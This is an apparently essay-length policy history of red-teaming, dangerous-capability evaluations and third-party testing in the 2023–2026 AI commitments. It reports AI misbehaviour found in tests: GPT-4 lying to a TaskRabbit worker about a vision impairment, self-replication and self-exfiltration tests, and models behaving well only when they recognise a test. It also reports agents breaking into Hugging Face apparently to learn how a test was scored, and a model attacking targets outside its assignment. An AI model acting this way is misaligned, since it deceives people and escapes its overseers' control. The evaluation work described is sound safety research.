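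Vice President Kamala Harris led the meeting on 4 May 2023. It lasted more than an hour, McCabe reported in *White House pushes tech CEOs to limit risks of AI*, and President Biden dropped in. The guests were the chief executives of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Microsoft (Satya Nadella) and Google's parent company, Alphabet (Sundar Pichai), according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *White House Announces Initiatives to Promote "Responsible" AI Innovation* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was not invited. The officials included Arati Prabhakar, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. They discussed the ability to evaluate the safety and security of AI systems, among other topics, according to MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility*.

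On the same day, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) announced that Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI would let the public test their models in August at DEF CON, a large hacker convention. The senior official on the press call said that "red-teaming has been really helpful and very successful in cybersecurity" and that the administration was now adapting it for language models.

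Alan Mislove, an assistant director at OSTP, writes in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) that the office gave the organisers of the DEF CON event technical help with designing the challenge. The organisers based the event on two government documents, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework. Thousands of people took part, including visitors from 16 community colleges. The event came three weeks after the commitments, so its results could not have shaped them, but the plan for it shows that the White House was promoting red-teaming by outsiders well before July.

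After the May meeting, the companies asked the White House for a follow-up meeting on cybersecurity threats and best practices, according to the official summary that CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2023) reprinted with comments from its staff. Anne Neuberger, a senior White House cybersecurity official, said the government had briefed leading AI companies on cybersecurity. In May she had also urged companies to consider watermarks, another practice that ended up on the list of commitments. The companies' request shows that they could influence the agenda, but it doesn't show which words they proposed for the commitments.

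The White House published the list on 21 July, eleven weeks after the first meeting, without naming its drafters. Ben Buchanan, one of its AI advisers, had worked at CSET before joining the government. CSET staff contributed to the 2020 paper, but Buchanan was not an author. His career makes it more plausible that somebody in the White House knew the proposals, but it doesn't establish that he wrote either pledge or used the paper.

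### How far the pledges match the 2020 proposals

| | Brundage and colleagues, April 2020 | White House text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who red-teams | In-house teams, and perhaps a community drawn from several organisations | Internal and external testers, including "independent domain experts" |
| What they look for | Safety and security flaws, including misuse that developers did not foresee | Weapons, hacking, tool use, self-copying models, bias |
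| What they share | Best practices and tools | Red-teaming procedures, in public reports |
| What bounties cover | Bias and safety problems | Weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors", or AI systems added to an existing programme |

The proposals could have influenced the pledges, which came more than three years later. Their structure is also similar. The 2020 paper presents bounties as a way for outsiders to add to the work of red teams, and the White House text introduces them because weaknesses may remain "even after robust red-teaming". But software companies had long combined internal testing with bounties, so anyone with a background in cybersecurity could have come up with the same arrangement.

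The most specific part of the first pledge, its list of dangers, does not come from the paper's recommendation on red-teaming. The White House also did not adopt the paper's most unusual idea, a shared community of red-teamers, although companies agreed under the second commitment to join a forum for developing common standards. The wording of the two pledges is therefore weak evidence of borrowing from the paper.

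Biden's executive order, issued three months later in October 2023, is a much closer match. Brundage and colleagues had defined a red-team exercise as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in a plan, organisation or technical system. The order defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Both definitions go on to describe the work as often performed by dedicated "red teams" that adopt an attacker's methods. Because the same phrases appear in the same order, the two definitions are unlikely to have been written independently.

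The executive order's definition almost certainly comes from the 2020 paper or from an older text that both drew on. It could have reached the drafters through a company document, since many of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI. The July commitments don't define red-teaming, so the match is not direct evidence about them, but it makes it more likely that the paper's ideas were circulating around the White House that year.

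The rival explanation is that officials wrote down what the leading companies already did. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) described red-teaming as something many AI companies already did. All four companies at the May meeting had tried it and had agreed to the DEF CON test before they signed the July list. Without the 2020 paper, officials would still have had a practice that the companies accepted and cybersecurity staff trusted.

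A White House official told reporters that some of the commitments would change what the companies were doing, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. The official had an interest in presenting the deal as an achievement and, in FedScoop's account, did not say which commitments were new. The text of the commitments is better evidence, because it lists more dangers to test for than Anthropic's crowdworkers had covered. Three of the seven signatories also had not joined the DEF CON announcement. The pledge therefore probably extended the leading firms' practice and spread it to others.

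The best-supported explanation for the red-teaming commitment is that the practice came to the companies and the White House from computer security, because a senior official described this route to reporters more than two months before the White House published the list. Research may have helped by adapting the idea to AI, and the 2020 paper probably did this partly through its authors at OpenAI and later Anthropic. This contributed to company practice, and only indirectly to government policy. In *Noteworthy*, Paul Scharre, one of the paper's CNAS authors, welcomed the pledges as a valuable first step but did not trace any of them to the paper.

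The case for research influence is somewhat stronger for bounties than for red-teaming, because the leading companies' practice doesn't explain the reference to "unsafe behaviors" as well. Paying for reports of what a model says or does was still rare. But a company can also meet the fourth commitment by adding its AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme, and the text doesn't require that programme to accept such reports. A company could arguably leave out the unsafe behaviours that Brundage and colleagues had added, pay only for conventional security flaws, and still claim to comply.

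### A pledge to test, without a standard

Critics objected more to the pledge's lack of detail than to red-teaming itself. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post on GovAI's research blog, pointed out that the commitments did not explain how test results would affect the decision to release a model. Companies did not have to brief their senior managers on the results before that decision, or give outside experts the final version of the model. The experts might therefore test an earlier version that later training would change. WilmerHale noted that the companies had not agreed on any common tests or benchmarks. The Associated Press, in a report that PBS carried as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), added that the pledges did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

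Feffer and colleagues later made the broadest case against relying on red-teaming. In all six exercises they examined, testers found harmful or risky behaviour, but no company withheld the model in response. Only three exercises led to published, specific examples, and outsiders often could not tell whether the company had fixed what its testers found. Testers with little time tended to repeat easy attacks. Feffer and colleagues also saw a conflict of interest: internal teams may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who might do so usually lack the power to enforce it.

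Feffer and colleagues then surveyed 104 research papers and found no agreement on what "red-teaming" meant. In 69 of them, researchers looked only for outputs that people might reasonably disagree about, such as violent or offensive text. Just 19 concentrated on harms that almost everyone would reject, such as leaking private data. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them.

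They were mainly criticising the executive order, and one of their complaints applies less to the July text. They objected that the order's definition did not specify which risks testers should look for, whereas the first July commitment names several. The July text is just as vague about who should test, for how long and with what access. Its drafters admitted as much, calling safety evaluation "an open area of scientific inquiry" and asking companies to help advance it. This defence has some merit. Anthropic's reviewers could not reliably agree on whether an attack had succeeded, so a strict pass mark in July 2023 would have rested on poor measurements. But even with the science at that stage, the White House could have required companies to brief their managers or to let outsiders test the final model.

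Other replies defended the commitments or red-teaming itself. Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, conceded that the commitments were easy to call weak, vague and late, especially beside the EU's planned AI law, but considered them important in the American context. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) responded to scepticism about current methods with case studies from its own work. The company's testers imitate real attacks on a whole product instead of only scoring the underlying model. Even Feffer and colleagues found that in every exercise red-teaming had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss. This finding is a good argument for red-teaming, but it doesn't answer Ee and O'Brien's question of what companies must do with the results.

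Michael Depp of CNAS raised a different objection to bounties. He thought the fourth commitment was generally a great idea for models that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can fix a reported flaw for every user at once. If anyone can download the model, each user has to apply the fix, and a careless report could alert attackers before they do. Meta released Llama 2 for download in the same week that it signed the commitments, which made no separate provision for such models.

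The vagueness also limits what a regulator could do. Kelley Drye had named the promise to test models as one of the easiest for the FTC to enforce. But without a definition or a minimum standard, the agency could probably act only against a company that did no red-teaming, and would struggle against one whose tests were short or easy to pass.

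## Tests for dangerous capabilities

The first White House commitment lists dangers for red-teamers to look for, but Brundage and colleagues offered no such list when they recommended red-teaming in 2020. A closer possible source is *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), published on 24 May 2023, two months before the pledges. It proposed that developers test their most capable models for abilities that could cause harm on a very large scale, and base decisions about training, release and security on the results.

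### What a model can do and what it tends to do

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (Shevlane et al., 2023) calls a risk extreme if it could kill tens of thousands of people, cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or badly disrupt the political order, for instance through a war between states. Developers already tested models for bias, falsehoods and toxic language, but very few tests looked for harm on this scale. Shevlane and colleagues thought this gap mattered because developers cannot fully predict what a model will learn in training. A model could become good at hacking without anyone trying to teach it.

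"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and alignment evaluations, which measure what it tends to do, including whether it pursues goals that nobody gave it, seeks power or resists being shut down.

A terrorist who uses a model supplies the bad intentions, so the model needs only the ability to cause harm. Without such a user, the danger depends on whether the model tends to use its abilities harmfully on its own. As a cautious rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it does not behave as intended. To release such a model, developers would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence of good behaviour.

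They expected tests of a model's tendencies to be the hardest to build. A chatbot may say that it doesn't object to being shut down, but this reveals little about what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent it. Testers would have to try a wide range of situations, including traps that tempt the model to misbehave, and eventually study its internal workings.

### From results to decisions

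Much of the paper is about how companies should act on test results. Before a large training run, a developer would test earlier models and small experimental ones for warning signs, and it would keep testing at intervals during the run. If the results were worrying enough, it would delay or pause the run. It could then investigate the cause, change the training method or settle for a weaker model. Shevlane and colleagues advised companies not to make firm promises to customers or investors about release dates, so that they could still change their plans.

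The developer would also use test results in a risk assessment before release, which would cover whether to release the model and with which safeguards. It would start with a small release and expand it as evidence of safety accumulated. Testing would continue afterwards, since users find unexpected uses and companies update their models. Even a model used only by the company's programmers might need testing before they use it, because it could insert vulnerabilities into their code unnoticed.

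The paper recommended telling regulators, outside researchers and other developers about worrying results, but a rival that learned of a strong new model might rush its own release and spend less time on safety. One suggestion was that developers report alignment problems to each other promptly, but report dangerous capabilities only once a model had passed a high threshold. The paper also recommended protecting risky models against outsiders, the company's own staff and the models themselves, for example by restricting a model's network access and requiring two people to authorise any change to the systems that run it.

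Thirteen of the paper's 21 authors worked for companies that signed the White House commitments two months later: ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. Two came from GovAI and one each from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Alignment Research Center. The other four had university posts. The paper thanks the participants of two events in February 2023, one of them a workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations that Jade Leung, an OpenAI author, helped to organise. Company staff were therefore discussing the idea at least five months before the commitments.

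### What ARC Evals tested on GPT-4

ARC Evals had already run one such test. OpenAI gave the group early access to GPT-4, and ARC tested whether the model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid a shutdown without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report released with the model in March 2023, describes the work.

ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code and gave it parts of the problem to solve. The tasks included setting up another language model on a new server, making a plan that accounted for its weaknesses, hiding traces of its activity, and tricking a particular person with a fraudulent message. In one exercise, the model asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

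ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at the task as a whole, and OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of it. The finding was preliminary. ARC could not give GPT-4 further training for the task, and it never had access to the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. According to Shevlane and colleagues, ARC Evals also tested Anthropic's Claude before its wider release. So two of the four companies at the White House meeting in May 2023 had already let an outside group run this kind of test.

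### The paper's list beside the pledge

The first nine rows of the table list the dangerous capabilities in the paper. The other four rows cover matters that only one of the two texts includes in its tests for severe harm, or that the two texts treat differently.

| Subject | Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | White House commitment 1, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Finding and exploiting flaws, evading detection | Helping to find and exploit flaws, with a note on defensive uses |
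| Weapons | Obtaining or building weapons, with a bioweapon as the example | Biological, chemical and radiological risks |
| Self-proliferation | Breaking out, copying its weights, earning money, running other AI systems | Making copies of itself, or "self-replicate" |
| Deception | Telling believable lies, impersonating a human | Absent |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing beliefs, talking people into unethical acts | Absent |
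| Political strategy | Planning to gain political influence | Absent |
| Long-horizon planning | Making and adapting plans with many steps | Absent |
| AI development | Building new AI systems, including dangerous ones | Absent |
| Situational awareness | Recognising when a test is under way | Absent |
| Tool use | Not on the list, but testers should try models with tools | System interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems |
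| Bias and discrimination | Left to existing tests | Included |
| Tendencies | Separate alignment evaluations | Absent |
| Effect of results | Delay or pause training, restrict or refuse release | Absent |

Only three of the nine capabilities appear in the pledge. The omission of deception and manipulation is surprising, because companies were already looking at both. OpenAI had published the TaskRabbit exchange, and Google DeepMind was developing a game in which a model tries to make an unsuspecting person say a chosen word. The published text gives no reason for the omissions. The drafters may have preferred to list dangers that security officials already recognised, or the companies may have objected to a duty to test for capabilities that nobody knew how to measure.

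The White House also left out the link between test results and decisions, as Ee and O'Brien pointed out for releases. A company could discover a serious danger, report it and release the model anyway without breaking its commitments. The same gap affects security, because the protection that companies promised for unreleased weights does not depend on what the tests find.

If the drafters had worked from the paper, the pledge would probably include something about the other six capabilities or the decisions that should follow a bad result. Their absence isn't conclusive, since the companies could have negotiated them away. But the three capabilities that appear in both documents are also the ones with the most other possible sources.

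### A closer match in OpenAI's own report

All five dangers in the White House pledge have a counterpart in the GPT-4 System Card, including the two missing from the paper's list. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for social bias, and it listed "interactions with other systems" among the risks it explored, similar to "system interaction and tool use" in the pledge. On hacking, OpenAI hired experts to test whether GPT-4 could "aid in computer vulnerability discovery, assessment, and exploitation", and the pledge covers whether systems can "aid vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use".

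These similarities are suggestive, but computer security specialists routinely use such phrases. OpenAI's report also covered twelve kinds of risk, so a drafter's list of five had a good chance of overlapping with it. Still, the report is a better match than the paper, and it was already public when officials first met the chief executives.

OpenAI quoted the definition of red-teaming from Brundage and colleagues word for word in the same report, which may also explain how that definition reached the executive order of October 2023.

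### Where "self-replicate" came from

The most distinctive term in the pledge is "self-replicate", which the White House put in quotation marks, perhaps because it borrowed the term. Shevlane and colleagues used "self-proliferation" for a broader ability that includes earning money and renting computing power. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 could not yet "autonomously replicate". It said in a footnote that this meant self-replication, an idea it traced back at least to the Morris worm, a program that copied itself across computers in 1988.

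At a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, recorded in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for two or three specific reforms. Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency, independent audits and a set of "dangerous capability evaluations" that a model must pass before release. He said one test OpenAI had used was whether a model can, in the wording of DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*, "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild". A model self-exfiltrates when it copies its own weights out of the developer's computers.

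Altman testified eight days before *Model evaluation for extreme risks* came out and nine weeks before the White House published its list. An official could have taken both the word and the test from his testimony, from the GPT-4 report or from a conversation with OpenAI. The phrase "dangerous capabilities", which appears in the second and sixth commitments, could also have come from either the paper or OpenAI, because Altman had used nearly the same phrase.

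This weakens the case for the paper but strengthens the case for ARC. ARC's was the only replication test that OpenAI described in its GPT-4 report, so Altman was very probably referring to it. ARC's work also influenced later company practice. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic later developed their own versions of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) includes an exercise similar to one of ARC's, setting up an open-source language model on a server.

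The concern about self-copying models therefore most likely passed from ARC to OpenAI, and from OpenAI to the White House. Self-copying is an odd danger to list beside weapons and hacking unless somebody had recently raised it, though a cybersecurity official who knew about computer worms might have thought of it unaided. This item is the best evidence in the first pledge that an outside research group affected the text. However, nobody has published a record of an official discussing ARC's work, so the link between OpenAI and the drafters remains an inference. ARC also depended on OpenAI to give it the model and publicise the result.

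### Other sources for the biological item

The weapons item has so many possible sources that its match with the paper is very weak evidence that the pledge drew on it. Governments have long treated biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as a single group of threats. OpenAI had recruited outside experts to test GPT-4 on all four. They found that it sometimes saved several hours of research compared with a search engine, though its answers were often too vague or inaccurate to use. The pledge's mention of radiological risks fits these tests better than it fits the paper's entry, whose only specific example is a bioweapon.

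Scientists had also produced alarming demonstrations, two of which Caleb Withers of CNAS described when he commented on the pledges. In the first, researchers reversed an AI tool for discovering medicines so that it proposed thousands of potential chemical weapons. In the second, researchers showed that a system built on GPT-4 could plan and carry out experiments, some of which involved making chemical weapons. Both demonstrations are about chemistry, so they explain the chemical part of the item better than the biological part. Withers was writing after the White House had published its list, so his comments are not evidence of what the drafters had read. Still, an official worried about weapons could have arrived at this item from such demonstrations, without relying on any research on AI evaluations.

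### What the British and Seoul texts took up

The UK processes document is much closer to the paper. It suggests testing at the same four stages that Shevlane and colleagues had recommended: on earlier or similar models before training, at checkpoints during training, before release, and at regular intervals afterwards. It adds that results during training could inform a decision to pause, and that companies should have processes for responding to what they find. It also lists deception and manipulation among the dangerous capabilities.

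The UK government also distinguished abilities from tendencies. It asked companies to test for "controllability", which it defined as models' "propensities to apply their capabilities" in ways that neither users nor developers want, and noted in a footnote that others call this "alignment". Shevlane and colleagues had written of a model's "propensity to harmfully apply its capabilities". This shared wording is a more specific link to the paper than anything in the White House pledge.

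The document gives "autonomous replication and adaptation" as its example of a controllability problem. ARC Evals had used this phrase in its first public report, which later became the paper *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). There it means a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges. It is an odd example because controllability is about what a model tends to do, not what it can do. The drafters seem to have combined ideas from two sources without fully reconciling them.

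Unlike the White House, the British government named organisations that had helped. It thanked the Alignment Research Center, GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, among others, for contributions such as commenting on drafts and suggesting practices. Each of the three had at least one author on the paper. The evidence of research influence therefore includes documented contributions as well as distinctive wording, although the government also showed the document to the companies before publication. Some of the text came from the White House pledge instead. The British item on weapons covers "developing, designing, acquiring, or using" biological, chemical or radiological weapons, the same four activities in the same order as the pledge.

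The Seoul commitments made testing part of a broader duty to assess risks against thresholds, which provided the previously missing connection between test results and decisions. But they dropped the American list of dangers, including the ability to "self-replicate", so each company could decide which capabilities mattered. The next day, 27 governments and the European Union signed a separate, more specific statement. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reported that the statement highlighted capabilities that would let AI systems evade human oversight.

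### What the tests can miss

Showing that a model has an ability is easier than showing that it lacks one. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance, so earlier tests would have underrated it. ARC's result for GPT-4 had a similar weakness, because the model might have done better with more training, as might a later version. Companies can also game the tests. Shevlane and colleagues compared this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company designed cars to pass official checks. Test material may also get into the training data by accident, so that the model learns it, and a model that can recognise a test might behave well only during the test.

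Shevlane and colleagues raised these problems and offered partial remedies. Testers can use clever prompts and extra training to bring out hidden abilities, keep some tests secret, and examine a model's internal workings. Google DeepMind likewise wrote that evaluation "is not a panacea". This is a reasonable reply to the worry about missed abilities, since an imperfect test still finds some dangers a company would otherwise overlook. It is less convincing for models that behave differently under test, because the 2023 paper could only list resistance to such deception as something researchers would ultimately need. A clean result can also do harm if it leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

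By 2026 outside testing before release had become more familiar. In September of that year, for example, METR (formerly ARC Evals) published a summary of its pre-release tests on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But test results remained hard to interpret. In OpenAI's 2024 tests, GPT-4o completed some of the steps in the full replication tasks but failed the tasks in all 100 trials. The 2025 paper on self-replication claimed success in its title but noted that every version of OpenAI's o1 model had failed two of the company's own replication-related tasks. Whether a model "can self-replicate" therefore depends partly on who designs the test. Testing had also become riskier. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a badly managed evaluation could cause real harm. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated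 and found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at working out how the test was scored.

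## Third-party testing before release

When ARC tested GPT-4, OpenAI chose which version ARC could use and published the results in its own report. Researchers who study audits wanted outside testers to have more access and independence than ARC had. The British government later put several similar conditions in writing, but neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments included them.

### Audits and invited tests

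Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, define an audit as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence about an organisation or system, evaluating it and reporting the result to the people concerned. They proposed three linked audits for large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT:

- A governance audit examines the company, including how it develops software, manages quality and assigns responsibility.
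- A model audit examines the model itself after its initial training and before release.
- An application audit examines a product built on the model, and continues after the product is in use.

Earlier AI audits had mostly covered systems with one purpose, such as screening job applicants. A language model can be used in many products, so its developer can't foresee every use, and an auditor who looks at a single product may miss a problem in the training data. Different kinds of audit also depend on each other. For example, monitoring a product after release requires a plan from the company, and a governance audit is needed to check that the plan exists.

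Mökander and colleagues also distinguish compliance audits from risk audits. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks a company or model against a fixed standard. In a risk audit, the auditor asks open-ended questions about how a system works and what could go wrong. They thought compliance audits alone would give too little assurance, because standards for language models did not yet exist.

Inviting experts to test a model is closest to a risk audit, but the company usually picks the experts and decides what they see. Without a standard, experts can report what they found but can't certify that the model passed. Government testers face the same limit. The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, tests models for the British government. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* said the science was too new for independent tests to serve as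 certification.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) draws lessons from 13 existing audit schemes, from nursing home inspections to financial audits. All the third-party schemes gave auditors some privileged access to information. Outsiders who studied AI systems often had no such access and took legal risks to get it. Researchers at New York University received a cease-and-desist order while studying how Facebook delivers advertisements, and the face recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups.

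Audits that companies commission can also be limited. HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, commissioned an audit that covered the documentation of only one of its assessments and included no independent evaluation of its data or models. Raji and colleagues concluded that an audit may be little different from a company checking itself if the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and has few obligations afterwards. They cited a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund, rather than the firm they were inspecting, paid them.

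The paper recommended an oversight board, modelled on the American body that supervises the auditors of listed companies. The board could vet AI auditors, set standards for their work and discipline those who broke the rules. Auditors would also file their reports in a register, so that a company could not hide a bad result. The paper's examples were mostly hiring software, face recognition and online advertising, but a frontier developer that picks its own testers creates the same conflict of interest.

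Mökander and colleagues agreed that auditors should be independent but thought audits would work only if companies actively collaborated, since developers have the most expertise and computing resources. Raji and colleagues were warier of collaboration and criticised a "cooperative audit" in which Pymetrics, another hiring company, helped to frame the questions. The two positions are partly compatible, because an auditor may need a company's engineers to explain a model without needing the company to choose the questions. But Mökander and colleagues left open who should conduct the audits and how to ensure that companies act on them, and the evidence Raji and colleagues collected suggests that an audit's value depends heavily on both.

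### From "independent domain experts" to "as appropriate"

The introduction to the July 2023 White House commitments describes external testing as part of a company's duty to make products safe before release. The pledge itself says only that red-teaming will include "drawing on independent domain experts". A company could arguably satisfy it by paying a few biologists to test a model for a day. The White House, British and Seoul texts differ mainly in the conditions they set for testers.

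| Subject | White House, July 2023 | UK processes document, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | Independent domain experts | Independent evaluators, with few conflicts of interest | External red-teamers; evaluators and governments "as appropriate" |
| Time | Absent | Sufficient, and longer for riskier or more complex models | Absent |
| Further training of the model | Absent | Included, with security | Absent |
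| Versions without safeguards | Absent | Included where possible | Absent |
| Related models and internal measurements | Absent | Included | Absent |
| Testers' freedom to publish | Absent | Included, with exceptions | Absent |
| Outside checks on the company's safety policy | Absent | Independent audits as one option | Company explains outsiders' role, "if at all" |

The UK government gave practical reasons for its conditions. Testers who can fine-tune a model, which means training it further, can find out what other people might do with it if its weights became widely available. Testing a version without safeguards shows what users could get from the model if they defeated them. Access to a model family, a set of models that differ in only one or two respects such as size, helps testers forecast what a larger model will be able to do. The government also suggested letting testers examine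 the filters and other software around a model, because they can't find every flaw in defences they haven't seen.

Some of the British conditions had large exceptions. Companies could stop testers from publishing proprietary information, details that might cause substantial harm, or anything that would have "an adverse effect on competition in the market". A company could try to use the competition exception to suppress an embarrassing result.

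At Seoul, companies repeated the American promise of external red-teaming but accepted none of the detailed British conditions. According to the copy in AGORA, their risk assessments should consider results from outside evaluators "as appropriate", which doesn't clearly oblige a company to commission any. They also promised to explain how outsiders help assess risks, but a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

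The Seoul text is broader than the White House list in one way, because a company must also explain what role outsiders have in judging whether its safety framework is adequate and whether the company follows it. Mökander and colleagues would call such a check a governance audit. But companies promised only to disclose that role and did not commit to an audit.

### Where the wording may have come from

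Independent audits were a well-known idea by the time officials negotiated the White House list. Mökander and colleagues quote an open letter in which Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that developers like his should "submit to independent audits before releasing new systems". He proposed audits again at the Senate in May 2023. Researchers had also publicly supported audits, but the July list, which OpenAI signed, does not include them. The companies may have resisted the idea in private, or officials may have wanted a promise that firms could keep immediately.

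Jonas Schuett is a possible link between the audit literature and the British document. He co-wrote *Auditing large language models* and worked at GovAI, which the government thanked for its help. But the document does not cite the paper. It cites a publication by a group of British regulators for its remark that the audit market was still young. The document's detailed conditions for testers also concern access to models more than audits of companies.

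ARC's experience with GPT-4 is a better match. ARC could not give the model further training for its task, and the UK government later listed the ability to do this as something testers needed. The government also thanked ARC, which documents a link between them. People who ran tests are therefore more likely to have influenced the government than people who wrote about audits. However, any competent tester might ask for the same things.

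### Governments as testers

The British government had sought early access to models before the White House published its list. In a June 2023 speech, the prime minister announced that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would offer UK researchers early access to new models, according to New Statesman's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* (2023).

At Bletchley on 2 November, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met the companies to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that the governments recognised an increasing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for models developed in their countries, before and after release. UK officials described this in a press release as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe.

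The companies agreed to much less than that description suggests. They and the governments "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, but the statement contains no explicit promise to hand over a model before release. It also doesn't mention letting testers fine-tune models or use versions without safeguards, both of which the British government had recommended six days earlier. It emphasises the role of the country where a developer builds its models, and most of the companies at the meeting were American. The new British institute therefore depended heavily on the companies' goodwill.

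By February 2024, UK AISI said it had begun testing models before release. In May, just before the Seoul summit, its *Fourth progress report* (2024) mentioned one such test and "real engagement" from the leading companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, however, cited recent press reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give UK AISI the access it had requested to their latest models.

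These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a company can hold talks for months without handing over a model. The British institute also had a reason to be tactful, because it needed the companies' cooperation for its next test. Private evaluators seemed to have no better access. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a blog post from May 2024, said that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 but apparently had no special access afterwards.

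In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced more specific, though still voluntary, agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The American and British institutes later jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them.

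In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI also gave figures for the "sufficient time" that the British document had left undefined. A first round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report. If the results are worrying, more thorough tests take another week or two, and the deepest ones, in which experts try to misuse the model by hand, can take several weeks. If a company offered access only a few days before launch, testers would have time for only part of the first round.

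The institute's other requirements largely repeated the British list of 2023. Its staff asked for a version of the model that tries to help with any request, and for the ability to switch off safeguards and fine-tune the model. They added requests for regular talks with the company's own testers and access to the results of internal tests.

Access has since improved, at least for some models. UK AISI now advertises its early access to leading models when recruiting staff. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, a September 2026 article in The Next Web, describes the institute's tests of the OpenAI model before its release. With OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, by tampering with software they relied on, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks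 were simulated, but testers who had to leave the filters on might have missed this tendency. The institute reported the results on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model, so the tests gave the public no warning before the release began.

### Why companies limit access

The most serious objection to outside testing is that it can leak the model, because a tester who downloads the weights creates another copy that someone could steal. The UK government accepted this objection and suggested that testers use a model only through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's computers, unless the testers could guarantee adequate security. It also suggested identity checks and watermarked copies. An ordinary interface may not allow fine-tuning or access to internal measurements, so the company may have to build a special one. That costs money, but it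 protects the weights without excluding testers.

Companies have also cited trade secrets and users' privacy to refuse outsiders access. Raji and colleagues reply that every audit system involves some access to confidential information, and that access need not be direct. For example, NIST tests face recognition by having companies run their own models through a custom interface, so they don't have to hand the models over. Confidentiality is therefore a poor reason to refuse all testing. The same arrangement may not be enough for dangerous-capability evaluations, because testers may also need to change the model or remove its safeguards.

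Time is a harder problem, since a company that waits for testers may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. The British institute tries to save time by writing and approving its tests before it receives a model, and by reserving the slowest tests for models that raise concern in the early rounds. Its staff also considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model. That would have the same weakness Ee and O'Brien identified in the White House pledge, because training could change the model after the experts had finished. The institute called the definition of "similar" an open scientific question.

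Testers also have information to protect. The British institute wants guarantees that companies will not log its tests, and it prefers not to reveal its full methods. A company that knew the tests could train a model to pass them. But a company that receives only a summary may be unable to reproduce or fix a flaw. The institute's staff acknowledged that they still had to work out with companies how much to share.

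### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Its first proposal was to embed third-party evaluators in AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to doing so unilaterally. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

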